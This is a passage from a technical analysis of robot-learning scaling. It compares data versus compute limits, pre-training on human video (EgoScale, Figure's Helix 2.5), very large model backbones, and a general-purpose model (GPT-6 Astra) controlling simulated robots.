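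GE-Act 2.0 offers some evidence that experience transfers between skills and robots. The developers also tested a second type of robot, for which six groups of skills had less than two hours of recordings each. In five of those groups, the robot had no successes with the smallest shared dataset but some with the largest. Its success rate at flipping objects reached 20 percent with only 1.2 hours recorded on that robot. Such transfer is not automatic, however, as Wang and colleagues had found that adding data from other robots could lower performance.

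### More recordings or more training on the same ones?

Wei and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of extra training. They pre-trained a model with a 4-billion-parameter backbone on a fixed set of 4,000 hours of handheld recordings and measured its error on held-out data along the way. The error fell by 61 percent over one pass and closely followed this formula:

L(S) = L∞ + A × S^(−0.268)

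S is the number of action chunks the model has processed, and L∞ is the floor that GEN-0's formula lacks. Halving the error above that floor takes about 13 times as many chunks.

It would be easy to read this as a law about the amount of data, since the model met new chunks throughout the pass. Wei and colleagues warn against that, and a short calculation shows why:

180,000 updates × 2,048 chunks ≈ 369 million chunks

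4,000 hours ≈ 14.4 million seconds

That is about 26 chunks for every second of recording, or roughly one per video frame. If the training software shuffled the chunks, as is usual, the model would have trained on about one chunk from each second after 4 percent of the pass. The rest of the pass mostly repeated the same moments, shifted by a fraction of a second. The error still kept falling, so the model was limited by compute for much of the pass.

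Performance improved more slowly on unfamiliar tasks. Across ten tasks absent from pre-training, the error fell by 41 percent, with an exponent of only −0.095. Tasks with utensils and tableware improved fastest, and cloth folding improved slowest. Over a third of the pre-training frames showed people placing objects, while less than 1 percent showed them folding textiles. More recordings of folding would probably help with that task much more than more computation on this dataset.

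The pre-training helped real robots. After the same post-training on 3,200 demonstrations per task, success across four tasks rose from 51 to 69 percent, with 160 trials for each version. Shirt folding was among the tasks that gained most, even though prediction error had improved least on unfamiliar cloth-folding tasks. UniWAM's developers report that prediction error tracked success closely as they added data, but that relationship evidently need not hold from one task to another.

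Extra computation stops helping sooner when there is less data. In one of the few comparisons with equal training, *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026) trained the same 2-billion-parameter model for 100,000 updates on between 5 and 100 percent of its recordings of people. Held-out error began to rise earlier with the smaller portions, while the model could benefit from longer training with the larger ones.

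As in the chess experiment, too little training can make extra data look useless. When Wei and colleagues post-trained π0.5 to insert the remote control, success rose from 37.5 percent with 400 demonstrations to 85 percent with 3,200, then fell to 82.5 percent with 6,400. They describe this as a plateau, but the final drop is one trial out of 40, and they used the same optimisation settings for every dataset. If those settings included the number of updates, the model made half as many passes through the 6,400 demonstrations as through the 3,200.

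The best evidence that more compute helps comes from world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, keeping the image-processing part fixed. Prediction error fell predictably as training compute grew. When a real robot used the models to plan simple tasks such as grasping and lifting, its success rate tended to rise with model size. The study is more systematic than GEN-0's comparison of three model sizes, but its tasks required little dexterity.

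### Why Generalist AI and Xiaomi disagree

Both companies have something to gain from their conclusions. Generalist AI raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). Its value depends partly on investors believing that it has solved the data problem and that larger models will keep improving. Xiaomi presents its 100,000-hour collection as the way past the data barrier, so it benefits if data is what other developers lack. Xiaomi has put its code and models online, so outsiders can test them, whereas Generalist AI's main figures come only from the company.

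The disagreement also has a technical reason. The two companies had very different amounts of data relative to the size of their models. GEN-0's smallest model had 1 billion parameters and a dataset of 270,000 hours. In Xiaomi's scaling tests, the smallest model had about 7,700 hours per billion parameters, 35 times less. Under the standard scaling law, GEN-0's smallest model needed more parameters, while Xiaomi's models had more to gain from additional recordings. Both companies could therefore be right about their own experiments.

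If this explanation is correct, Xiaomi could use the rest of its data without running into GEN-0's problem. Training its 2.6-billion-parameter model on all 100,000 hours would give about 38,000 hours per billion parameters, almost the same as GEN-0's 7-billion-parameter model, which was still improving. With a million hours, the ratio would be about 385,000, higher than for the GEN-0 models that stalled. Xiaomi would then probably need a larger model as well, and training compute would have to grow faster than the dataset.

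## Can video of people replace demonstrations on robots?

Video of people can replace many, but not all, of the demonstrations a robot would otherwise need. In two large tests from 2026, by NVIDIA and the humanoid-robot company Figure, pre-training on such video made robots much better at tasks like unscrewing bottle caps and folding towels. Both companies still had to train their robots on separate data for each task.

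Video is attractive because people can record it quickly. Handheld grippers already let people collect data without a robot, but everyone who records needs the device. Video requires only a camera, so collecting a million hours or more is feasible.

### What a video leaves out

Unlike a teleoperated recording, a video contains no robot commands, so a policy can't imitate it until someone works out which actions the person took. *DexWild* (2025) notes that methods based on internet video benefit from its variety but usually fail to capture the precise motor commands that real manipulation requires.

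Video also doesn't show force. Fingers resting on a syringe look almost the same as fingers squeezing it. Many robot hands take target joint angles as commands, and they press on an object when those angles would put the fingers slightly inside it. To make the hand press, its operator deliberately aims slightly past the surface, and the recorded commands include that extra distance, while a video shows only where the fingers stopped.

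The most direct way to recover the actions is to track the hands. Software estimates the position of each finger joint, and a second program finds the robot joint angles that best match that pose. The estimates can be rough. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cites a position error of about 1.7 cm for the Quest 3, a consumer headset, which is larger than the 1 cm clearance of the loosest peg in Xu and colleagues' precision experiments.

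People move differently from robots, so better tracking solves only part of the problem. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied both difficulties in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, using 28 hours of natural movement with accurate hand positions. More accurate positions helped, but the difference in movement still caused problems until parts of the network specialised in either people or robots. With that change, success rose by 29.7 percentage points across six tasks when robot data were scarce.

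Some developers skip hand tracking. One approach is to train a model to compress the change between video frames into a short code, called a latent action, which stands in for the robot command that the video lacks. Another is to train a model to predict future frames, then use a smaller amount of robot data to connect the predicted frames to movements.

### Twenty thousand hours of tracked hands

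*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used hand tracking on 20,854 hours of first-person video, more than 20 times as much as earlier studies of this kind. The video covers 9,869 scenes, including homes, repair shops and clothing stores. The hand estimates are noisy for most of it, so the team included 829 hours with accurate estimates from *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025), recorded at Apple with a headset that tracks every joint of each hand.

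Software located the camera and 21 points on each hand in every frame. The team then described arm movement by how far the wrist had moved since the start of the action chunk:

ΔW(t) = W(0)^(−1) × W(t)

W(t) is the wrist's position and orientation at time t. Multiplying by the inverse of the starting pose removes the effect of where the person was standing or looking, so the same formula works for a person and a robot. The team converted the tracked finger points into angles for a robot hand with 22 separately controlled joints.

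Finger angles were important in pre-training. When pre-trained on wrist movement alone, the robot did poorly on every task and often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

The test tasks depended on the fingers much more than the tasks in most scaling studies do. The robot rolled up shirts, separated one card from a deck, picked up fruit with tongs, unscrewed bottle caps and moved liquid between tubes with a syringe. Zheng and colleagues added 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each task except shirt rolling, for which they added 20.

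Average task completion rose from 0.30 after pre-training on 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 after 20,000 hours, with tests at 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 hours in between. If the gap to full completion follows a power law in the amount of video, ten times as much video removes about 49 percent of the gap. Xiaomi's figure for handheld-gripper data was 50 percent. The tasks and scoring differ too much for a close comparison, but robots do not seem to improve much more slowly with added hours of video than with added hours of gripper data.

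The team also fitted a formula to the error in predicting people's wrist and hand movements in held-out video:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

According to the paper, D is the number of hours. That can't be right, because the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours. It works if D is in thousands of hours, with an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. Each doubling lowers the error by about 0.002, whereas in a power law each doubling lowers it by the same proportion. The error would reach zero at around 3 million hours, so improvement must slow down before then. (The constants are rounded, and the true crossing point could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 18 million.)

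EgoScale also shows when training is short of data and when it is short of compute. With 1,000 or 2,000 hours of video, held-out error fell at first, then levelled off or rose. More computation on the same video would not have lowered it, so those models were data-limited, at least by this measure. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the error fell throughout training. The full-size run used 100,000 updates of 8,192 examples each, or about 11 examples for every second of video. The model had probably seen most moments several times and was still improving, as with Wei and colleagues' handheld recordings, so it might well have gained from more compute.

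### Adding a little robot data

Zheng and colleagues got their best results by adding a short stage between pre-training and the task demonstrations. Using the same camera set-up, they recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of the robot doing 344 tabletop tasks. This stage teaches the model how a person's movement corresponds to the robot's.

With both stages, the robot could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 matching demonstrations by people. It succeeded in 88 percent of trials at folding a shirt and 55 percent at unscrewing water bottles. Models that lacked either stage failed. The robot had practised folding towels during the extra stage, according to the project's web page, NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026), which makes the shirt result less surprising.

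Pre-training on video of people also helped a different robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands. It raised success by over 30 percentage points on both test tasks when the extra training stage included some recordings from that robot. The benefit is therefore less likely to have come mainly from a close match between the 22-joint hand and a human one.

### Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes

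Through its Index app, Figure pays people to film themselves doing chores or their jobs. The company's *Introducing Index* reports 16 million uploaded videos, $15 million in payments and 30 minutes of new video every second. That is about 43,200 hours a day, twice the whole EgoScale collection. At that rate, Figure would receive 3 million hours in about ten weeks, the amount at which NVIDIA's formula reaches zero error.

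Figure removes poor, fraudulent and near-duplicate recordings from these hours, but does not say how much remains. It counts 116 environments per 1,000 hours, while EgoScale has about 470 scenes per 1,000 hours. The two companies may define a place differently. If they define it the same way, an hour of Index video could be less useful than an hour of EgoScale video, because Lin, Hu and colleagues found that new places help far more than repetition in old ones.

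In September 2026, Figure tested what this data adds. It trained two versions of a policy for its humanoid robot with the same architecture, settings and task data. One version started from random weights. The other, Helix 2.5, was first pre-trained on Index, and that pre-training also started from random weights, without an image-and-text backbone. Figure then took the robot to 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had collected no data.

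박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, gives the number of successes from Figure's chart:

| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Putting away 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All tasks | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

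Figure's text gives the first total as 9 percent, but the counts work out to 8.3 percent. Either way, the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Under the strict scoring, a trial failed if the robot left out a single toy, ran out of time or needed a person to step in for safety. If the robot handled each toy independently, 40 percent success with 14 toys would mean getting each one right about 94 percent of the time. The version without Index, which succeeded in 5 percent of trials, would have gotten each one right about 81 percent of the time. Pre-training may therefore have cut mistakes per toy by about two-thirds, a large improvement but less dramatic than the rise from 5 to 40 percent.

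The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had fine-tuned a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each task with data recorded elsewhere. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind, and that no test task made up more than 1.90 percent of the pre-training data. Even 1.90 percent could be a lot of practice in a collection this large. The same share of one day's uploads is about 820 hours, six times what Hugging Face recorded for its shirt-folding project.

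Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with its predecessor, Helix 02, which learned from data collected in the place where it would work. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that the new model needed half as much task data. It was still slow and took over five minutes to fold four towels in one demonstration.

### What Figure's critics dispute

Two competitors were unimpressed by Figure's results. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) quotes Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, as saying that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday's own robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 percent. Each of Figure's trials required success on four towels in a row, so its 62 percent success rate would correspond to about 89 percent per towel. The gap per item is therefore smaller than the gap between 62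 and 99.1 percent, though still large, and Sunday did not test its robot in 30 unfamiliar homes as Figure did.

Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, went further and argued that the results prove imitation learning can't generalise, because a system that generalises should work every time. That standard is too strict, since it would also mean that a robot that fails occasionally in its own laboratory hasn't learned the task there. A better test of generalisation would compare success in the new homes with success in homes that supplied training data. The comparison with Helix 02 is similar to this test, but it involves two different models, which Figure says had similar success rates.

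A more important limit is that Figure's pre-trained version used both much more data and much more computation than the version it was compared with, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The other version also had no pre-training of any kind. Most robot developers start from a backbone trained on web images and text, and the experiment doesn't show how much Index would add to that.

Figure's scaling law has a similar gap, because it covers only the error in predicting a robot's next action and not how well the robot performs. The company pre-trained four models on nested portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, and kept model size and the task data fixed. The error fell smoothly with each doubling of the data. Results from the three smaller runs predicted that of the largest to within 0.54 percent of the total change, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*.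 Figure calls this the first human-to-robot scaling law measured on a humanoid. It shows that more video of people improves predictions of a robot's actions, whereas NVIDIA's formula predicts the movements of people. Of the two, only NVIDIA's study measured how robots performed at each data size.

Figure is planning for a shortage of compute as well as data. It has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for training Helix, with deployment due to begin in the second half of 2027. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that the commitment covers up to 100,000 NVIDIA chips. Figure receives tens of thousands of hours of video a day, so it could plausibly use them, but its scaling law holds model size fixed and so doesn't show how much a larger model would help.

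### Is it the video or the extra computation?

An experiment at the Toyota Research Institute helps separate the two. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 policies on different mixtures of data and tested them in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. They trained a basic policy on 523 hours of recordings from the robots they were testing, then added other sources, including 2,271 hours of first-person video.

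The policy learned from the video in two ways. In one, a model turned each movement into latent actions, which the policy learned to predict. In the other, an image-and-text model described the movements in words, and the policy's backbone learned to produce those descriptions.

A policy that learned latent actions from video before training on robot data did better on unfamiliar tasks, but it had also trained for longer. Lin, Arora and colleagues found that adding latent actions brought no further benefit to a policy that had an extra stage of training on data from other robots. They suspect that the original gain came from more computation rather than from anything in the video.

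A comparison with and without pre-training can therefore overstate the value of the video itself. That doesn't mean Figure's gain came from compute alone. The rise from 8 to 56 percent is a much larger effect, and repeated training on a small set of task data would probably have led to overfitting long before it used as much compute as Index did.

Latent actions helped when the policy had few robot recordings, and helped less as the team added more. This fits the other studies, since Zheng and colleagues had at most 100 robot demonstrations per task, and Li and colleagues reported their large gain in a setting with little robot data.

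Written descriptions of the video were more widely useful. They helped the policy perform unfamiliar tasks, cope with changed lighting and backgrounds, and follow instructions, especially those involving objects that were not in the robot data. They made no significant difference to tasks the policy had already learned. The policy seems to learn what objects are and what to do with them from such descriptions, and the details of movement from the robot data.

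Toyota's policies did become more precise with the full mixture of useful sources, which included web images with text and recordings from other robots as well as video of people. After fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations per task, the final model averaged 90.2 percent completion on three long tasks, such as capping a bottle and packing it in a bag. Policies trained without the mixture often failed to line up the cap. It is unclear how much of this improvement, if any, came from the video, because the team added all the sources together.

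Lin, Arora and colleagues did not try hand tracking, and they suggest that adding detailed finger movements could help. Their results are therefore evidence against latent actions more than against video in general. EgoScale's wrist-only results support this reading, because video without finger detail also did little for dexterous tasks there.

General web video would be a much larger source than either company's collection. The robotics company Rhoda AI trains a model to predict video and then adapts it to control robots. The Robot Report puts Rhoda's pre-training set at hundreds of millions of videos. RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* describes the set as hundreds of years of footage, or at least 1.7 million hours. It also reports that Rhoda can teach the model a new multi-step task with as little as 20 hours of data. Predicting frames requires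 no hand labels, so web video is unlikely to run out soon. Processing so much video makes compute a more likely limit on pre-training for a developer who takes this route, even if robot data still limit the final skill.

### How much video is worth an hour of robot data?

A fixed exchange rate between data sources would make it much easier to plan a training set. *Teleoperation, Simulation, or Human Video?* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "data utilization law" for comparing the three. *Robot Training Data Strategy*, a guide from the training-data supplier Shaip, reports, citing 2025 research on such a law, that about eight simulated samples give the same benefit as one teleoperated sample on tasks like those in training.

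A single number of this kind probably won't hold for video of people. By EgoScale's formula, an extra hour of video lowers the error a twentieth as much for a developer who has 20,000 hours as for one who has 1,000. The first few robot demonstrations are also each worth much more than the thousandth.

EgoScale allows one rough comparison. On most tasks, pre-training on the full video collection beat training on just the 54 hours of matched recordings, only 4 of which came from the robot. An average hour of video was therefore worth at least 1/390 of an hour of matched data, though this is a weak lower bound. Combining the two sources worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the model learns different things from each. If so, no amount of video can fully make up for having no matched data.

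The rate may also depend on what a model learned earlier. Physical Intelligence added video of people when fine-tuning π0.5 and found that the robot could then handle situations shown only in the video. The gain was largest when pre-training had covered many tasks, places and types of robot. Robot data therefore made the video more useful, the opposite of its effect in Toyota's experiment.

These results are compatible if the two kinds of robot data have different effects. Varied robot recordings in pre-training may help a model match a human hand's actions to a gripper's. Extra recordings of the target robot may teach the model what it would otherwise have learned from video. A developer could then get the most from video by having a little robot data on many tasks, which is how NVIDIA designed its matched recordings.

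### What remains scarce

Video of people largely solves the shortage of varied scenes and objects. It also shows how people order the steps of a task and move their hands. But it doesn't provide information about contact, such as how hard to grip, what slipping feels like, or which command makes a particular robot's fingers press with the right force.

Figure's earlier work fits this division. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure's robot learned to navigate cluttered rooms in response to spoken or written requests, using only video of people. Choosing a path involves little contact with objects. Helix 2.5 still needed task data for towels and beds. After a single robot demonstration, EgoScale's robot sometimes failed by losing its steady grip after unscrewing a bottle cap.

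No study here tests whether force data is what video lacks, though. Robot demonstrations also teach a policy about the robot's cameras, arms and delays, and that information could account for much of their value. Researchers could test this by training two policies on the same video and the same number of robot demonstrations, with force measurements in only one set of demonstrations.

Researchers are trying to add information about touch to video. *Ego2Contact* (2026) predicts touch from first-person video, while *Ego2Real* (2026) learns from human demonstrations recorded with both cameras and touch sensors. Reliable predictions of touch from images would make old video more useful, but if people have to wear sensors, developers will again need special equipment for every hour they record.

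With video of people, the remaining shortage of robot demonstrations may be much smaller than the original one. If a robot needs 100 one-minute demonstrations for every dexterous task, as in most of NVIDIA's tests, a thousand tasks would take about 1,700 hours of teleoperation, and leading developers already have 10,000 or more. But NVIDIA's robot reached an average completion score of only 0.71 with that many demonstrations per task and 20,000 hours of video. Reliable work will take more demonstrations, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the number could rise very steeply for tasks with tight tolerances.

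## Do larger general-purpose models make better robot policies?

Leading general-purpose models have used far more training computation than any robot-specific training run, and some of the benefit carries over to physical skill. Pre-training on huge amounts of text and images makes robots better at choosing what to do, finding the right object and recovering from mistakes. It has helped much less with controlling fingers and contact.

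Researchers tested this in two ways in autumn 2026. Some gave a trained policy a much larger backbone than usual, and others let a general-purpose model control a robot directly, with no robot-specific training.

### A backbone of 552 billion parameters

Most VLAs have backbones of a few billion parameters. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a policy on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and compared it with policies built on five backbones of 2 to 32 billion parameters. They froze every backbone, so only the action module learned from the demonstrations. On each benchmark, the action module for every backbone had the same design, random starting weights, demonstrations and number of updates. Freezing also saved computation, because the team could run each image through the backbone once and reuse the stored result throughout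 training.

The table shows success rates on ten simulated tabletop tasks from the benchmark LIBERO-Goal.

| Demonstrations per task | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| 25 | 85.2% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |

With 10 demonstrations per task, the largest backbone did slightly better than the 2-billion-parameter one with 50. General pre-training therefore replaced about four-fifths of the robot data in this test. The largest backbone's advantage shrank with more demonstrations. With 50 per task, the 32-billion-parameter backbone matched it, and on a set of longer tasks the 8-billion-parameter one was slightly ahead.

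Part of the larger models' advantage also came from stopping training early. Every policy in the table was trained for 5,000 updates. When Yu and colleagues trained the smallest one for 40,000 updates on five demonstrations per task, its success rate rose from 39.4 to 69.6 percent. The largest gained nothing from extra training on these tasks, so the gap fell from 38 percentage points to about 8. On the longer tasks, a gap of 21 points remained after 20,000 updates. A developer with a small backbone can thus close some of the gap by using more compute to train on the same demonstrations.

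The larger backbone helped more when the scene changed. It averaged 45.1 percent on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the objects or surroundings after training, while no smaller backbone exceeded 31.3 percent. In unfamiliar simulated kitchens, its lead grew from 5 points with 30 demonstrations per task to 9 points with 100. A larger backbone's advantage therefore does not always shrink as robot data increase, at least when the robot has to work somewhere new.

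Yu and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot, which had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a power strip. With the charger near its usual training position, the largest version succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and a 2-billion-parameter version in 4 of 10. If the two were equally good, the larger one would get a lead this big by chance about 3 percent of the time. All the failures came during insertion, so the larger backbone seems to have helped with fine alignment and not only with understanding the task. The two policies had almost the same error on held-out demonstrations, 0.0094 and 0.0095, so prediction error was again a poor guide to success.

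Robot data helped nearly as much. A version with the small backbone from π0.5, already trained on a large amount of robot data, succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. When the testers moved the charger or the power strip farther than in most demonstrations, the largest backbone succeeded in 8 of 15 trials, π0.5's in 7 and the 2-billion-parameter one in 5.

The gains were small when the robot had two multi-fingered hands. Across five simulated tasks with full randomisation, the largest backbone averaged a 24.4 percent success rate and the best smaller one 22.1 percent. The largest did best at unlocking a tablet and moving discs between pegs, but succeeded only 15.3 and 14.0 percent of the time. On an assembly task, no backbone got above 1.3 percent, or 2 successes in 150 trials. Even when only the objects varied, the best result on that task was 11.3 percent. Each policy had 100 human demonstrations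 per task, so these tasks may mostly need more or different demonstrations.

### Is size the cause?

The experiment doesn't show that size produced these gains, because the largest backbone differs from the others in more than size. It comes from a different model family and is a "mixture of experts", which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, whereas the smaller backbones use all of theirs. The policy also runs only the first 20 of this backbone's 40 layers, so the full count of 552 billion parameters overstates how much of the model is used. The largest backbone also divides what the robot sees into more tokens, typically 568 per observation in the kitchen tests, compared with 212 for the others. The finer visual detail could by itself help a robot line up a plug.

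Comparisons within one model family isolate the effect of size better, and they show a much smaller benefit. Going from 2 to 32 billion parameters raised average success on the standard LIBERO tasks by only 2 to 3 points. In altered scenes, success rose from 23.3 to 30.1 percent in one family and fell from 29.3 to 22.8 percent in the other. In the kitchens with 100 demonstrations, the 2-billion-parameter backbones scored 45.2 and 42.8 percent, and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 43.3 percent.

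So either something changes between 32 and 552 billion parameters, or much of the gain comes from the model's newer design, pre-training data or more detailed image input. Yu and colleagues trained each policy only once, so small differences are hard to interpret. Testing several sizes of DeepSeek model with the same number of image tokens would resolve most of this uncertainty.

### Control with no robot training

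GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the model to control a two-armed robot in RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks.

At each turn, Astra receives images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, along with the position, angle and opening of each gripper. It replies with a target, such as a new height in metres for the left gripper. It has to estimate the coordinates from the images, because it gets no depth measurements or object positions. Planning software with no learned parts then finds a path for the joints and moves the arm. Astra receives new images and a report of how far the gripper ended up from the target, and chooses the next target. An attempt lasts at most 100 turns by default.

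Astra succeeded in 22.5 percent of 2,100 trials, a higher rate than any of the 40 trained robot policies on the public leaderboard. The table compares Astra with the two best of those policies and with an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5.

| Kind of task | Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% | 0% |
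| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% | 0.9% |

Astra's lead depends on the open-ended tasks, where the trained policies almost always fail. Without those tasks, DM0.5 would average about 24 percent and Astra about 20. The gaps are wider on single tasks. Astra arranged blocks into the largest possible number in 60 percent of trials, while the best trained policy succeeded in under 5 percent. Astra never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, while the best trained policy succeeded in 59 percent of trials. The comparison also favours Astra somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues gave it, but not the trained policies, a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

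They also tried Astra on real robots, but stopped after it repeatedly chose unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in under 1 percent of trials with the same cameras, commands and planning software as Astra, which shows how much the model itself matters. A DeepSeek-Flash model reached 1.9 percent in a smaller test. ScaleVLA's backbone comes from the same line of DeepSeek models, so a model can apparently contain information useful for control without being able to control a robot by itself. A trained action module can use that information directly.

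### The model or its tools?

Astra's success rate also depends heavily on the software around it. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed, changed its tools, and tested each version on 111 RoboDojo attempts covering all 42 tasks. The score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, and each row of the table adds to the setup in the row above.

| Tools | Score | Success rate | Minimum cost per attempt |
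|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 29.7 | 22.5% | not reported |
| Keep every image from the attempt | 34.7 | 27.1% | $3.76 |
| Stop each movement after 0.8 seconds | 38.0 | 31.0% | $4.94 |
| Report the gripper's measured opening and forces | 39.8 | 33.3% | $5.51 |
| Add depth estimated from the images | 42.4 | 35.4% | $7.74 |
| Let the model run code, with no limit on turns | 50.3 | 43.3% | $12.53 |

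Better tools nearly doubled the success rate without further training the model. Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, so the changes of two or three points between versions could be noise, but the overall rise is too large to be noise.

The tools helped mainly by correcting Astra's common errors. In a review of 42 attempts, depth images cut the number of times a gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16. The estimated distances were wrong by tens of centimetres, but they put surfaces in the right order from near to far, which seems to have been enough. Astra used code almost entirely for geometry. On one layout of the tube task, it calculated a tube's position from the camera images and sent the gripper to within 1.2 millimetres of that point. It placed all three tubes, which it had not done with depth images alone.

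With these changes, Astra's score on precision tasks rose from 12.7 to 29.1, slightly above the 24.8 DM0.5 scored in the full evaluation. Much of the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found therefore came from the set-up rather than the model. More elaborate aids, including named skills such as "pick" and "handover" and grasps suggested by a separate trained model, did not help.

Computation at run time matters for careful work, but Astra was already using about as much as it could benefit from. Before the depth images and code were available, it scored 33.3 with low reasoning effort, 38.0 with medium and 37.4 with high. Its precision score was 25.0 with medium effort but 5.3 with low.

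With the same tools, replacing GPT-5.5 with Astra raised the success rate about 25-fold. Better tools then roughly doubled Astra's success rate. Neither study tried GPT-5.5 with the improved tools, so they don't show whether an older model could have used them.

Researchers disagree about whether Astra can learn a task from a demonstration in its prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding one example lowered success from 22.9 to 17.9 percent when the example was images with gripper positions, and to 12.9 percent when it was text. Wang and colleagues found no clear effect. But Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, raised success on five tasks from 64 to 86 percent by giving Astra video frames, written steps and the recorded movements. Their tasks were simpler and used a single arm, which may explain the difference. On two-armed tasks, knowing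 the right plan often isn't enough. In a mahjong task, for example, Astra copied a handover from the demonstration and then knocked over the row of tiles.

### Pairing a general model with a trained policy

In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), the robotics company Galbot tested whether Astra works better alone or as a supervisor. When Astra supervises, π0.5 proposes a short sequence of movements, and Astra either accepts the beginning of it or substitutes a correction. The table gives success rates in simulation, except in the last row, which shows average scores out of 100 with partial credit.

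| Tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten two-armed RoboDojo tasks | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten single-arm tasks, mostly pick-and-place | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Fifteen mobile kitchen tasks | 23% | 33% | 39% |
| Ten tasks with multi-fingered hands | 44 | 17 | 62 |

The combination helped most where π0.5 had trained on demonstrations of the task, as it had for RoboDojo and the multi-fingered hands. π0.5 had no training data for the single-arm tasks, and Astra did slightly better on those alone. With the multi-fingered hands, Astra supplied only 12 percent of the movements and π0.5 the rest, but Astra's corrections raised the average score by 17 points. The kitchen result is weaker evidence, because 29 successes in 75 attempts is not clearly better than Astra's 25.

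In one disc-stacking trial, π0.5 was about to release a small disc while it was still above the stack. Astra delayed the release, lowered the disc in small steps until it touched the stack, and returned control to π0.5 to open the fingers and withdraw. Astra detected and corrected the error, but it relied on the trained policy for most of the finger movement.

Supervision can also reduce performance. π0.5 alone set up a coffee mug in three of five attempts, but with Astra supervising, it failed in all five. Astra sometimes failed to recognise when the policy was already doing well. The Galbot Team gave each method only five attempts per task, so results for individual tasks are imprecise.

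### Slow decisions

A robot needs to decide often because contact changes quickly. An object that slips from a gripper falls about 23 centimetres in the 216 milliseconds that ScaleVLA's largest version typically takes to produce an action chunk. The robot can keep moving while the policy computes the next chunk, but it then acts on an old view of the scene.

ScaleVLA keeps the delay this short by never generating text. The backbone processes each observation once, and the action module turns the result directly into movement. The 2-billion-parameter version takes 115 milliseconds on one H200 chip, while the largest needs four chips and uses about 7.5 times as much chip time per decision. On the real robot the delay rose to 384 milliseconds, but the larger version still completed its successful trials in a median of 114 seconds, compared with 147 for the small one, because it spent less time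 fumbling with the plug.

Controlling a robot through a reasoning model is far slower than using a specialised planner or trained policy. In Galbot's walking test, Astra made 250 decisions for 30 seconds of movement, with the simulator paused during each one. Each decision took nearly 40 seconds, for a total of about 2 hours and 45 minutes. A specialised walking planner needed about 0.08 seconds per decision. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 28 minutes per RoboDojo attempt, more than ten times as long as trained policies took.

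Pausing the simulation while the model computes inflates Astra's results, compared with a real robot, on some tasks but not others. A block on a table stays put, so a slow robot still succeeds eventually. In pouring, catching or stopping a slip, the scene keeps changing during the delay, which can make a real robot fail. A success rate from a paused simulator is therefore a fair measure of the model's reasoning, but not of how well it would control a robot in a real setting such as a kitchen.

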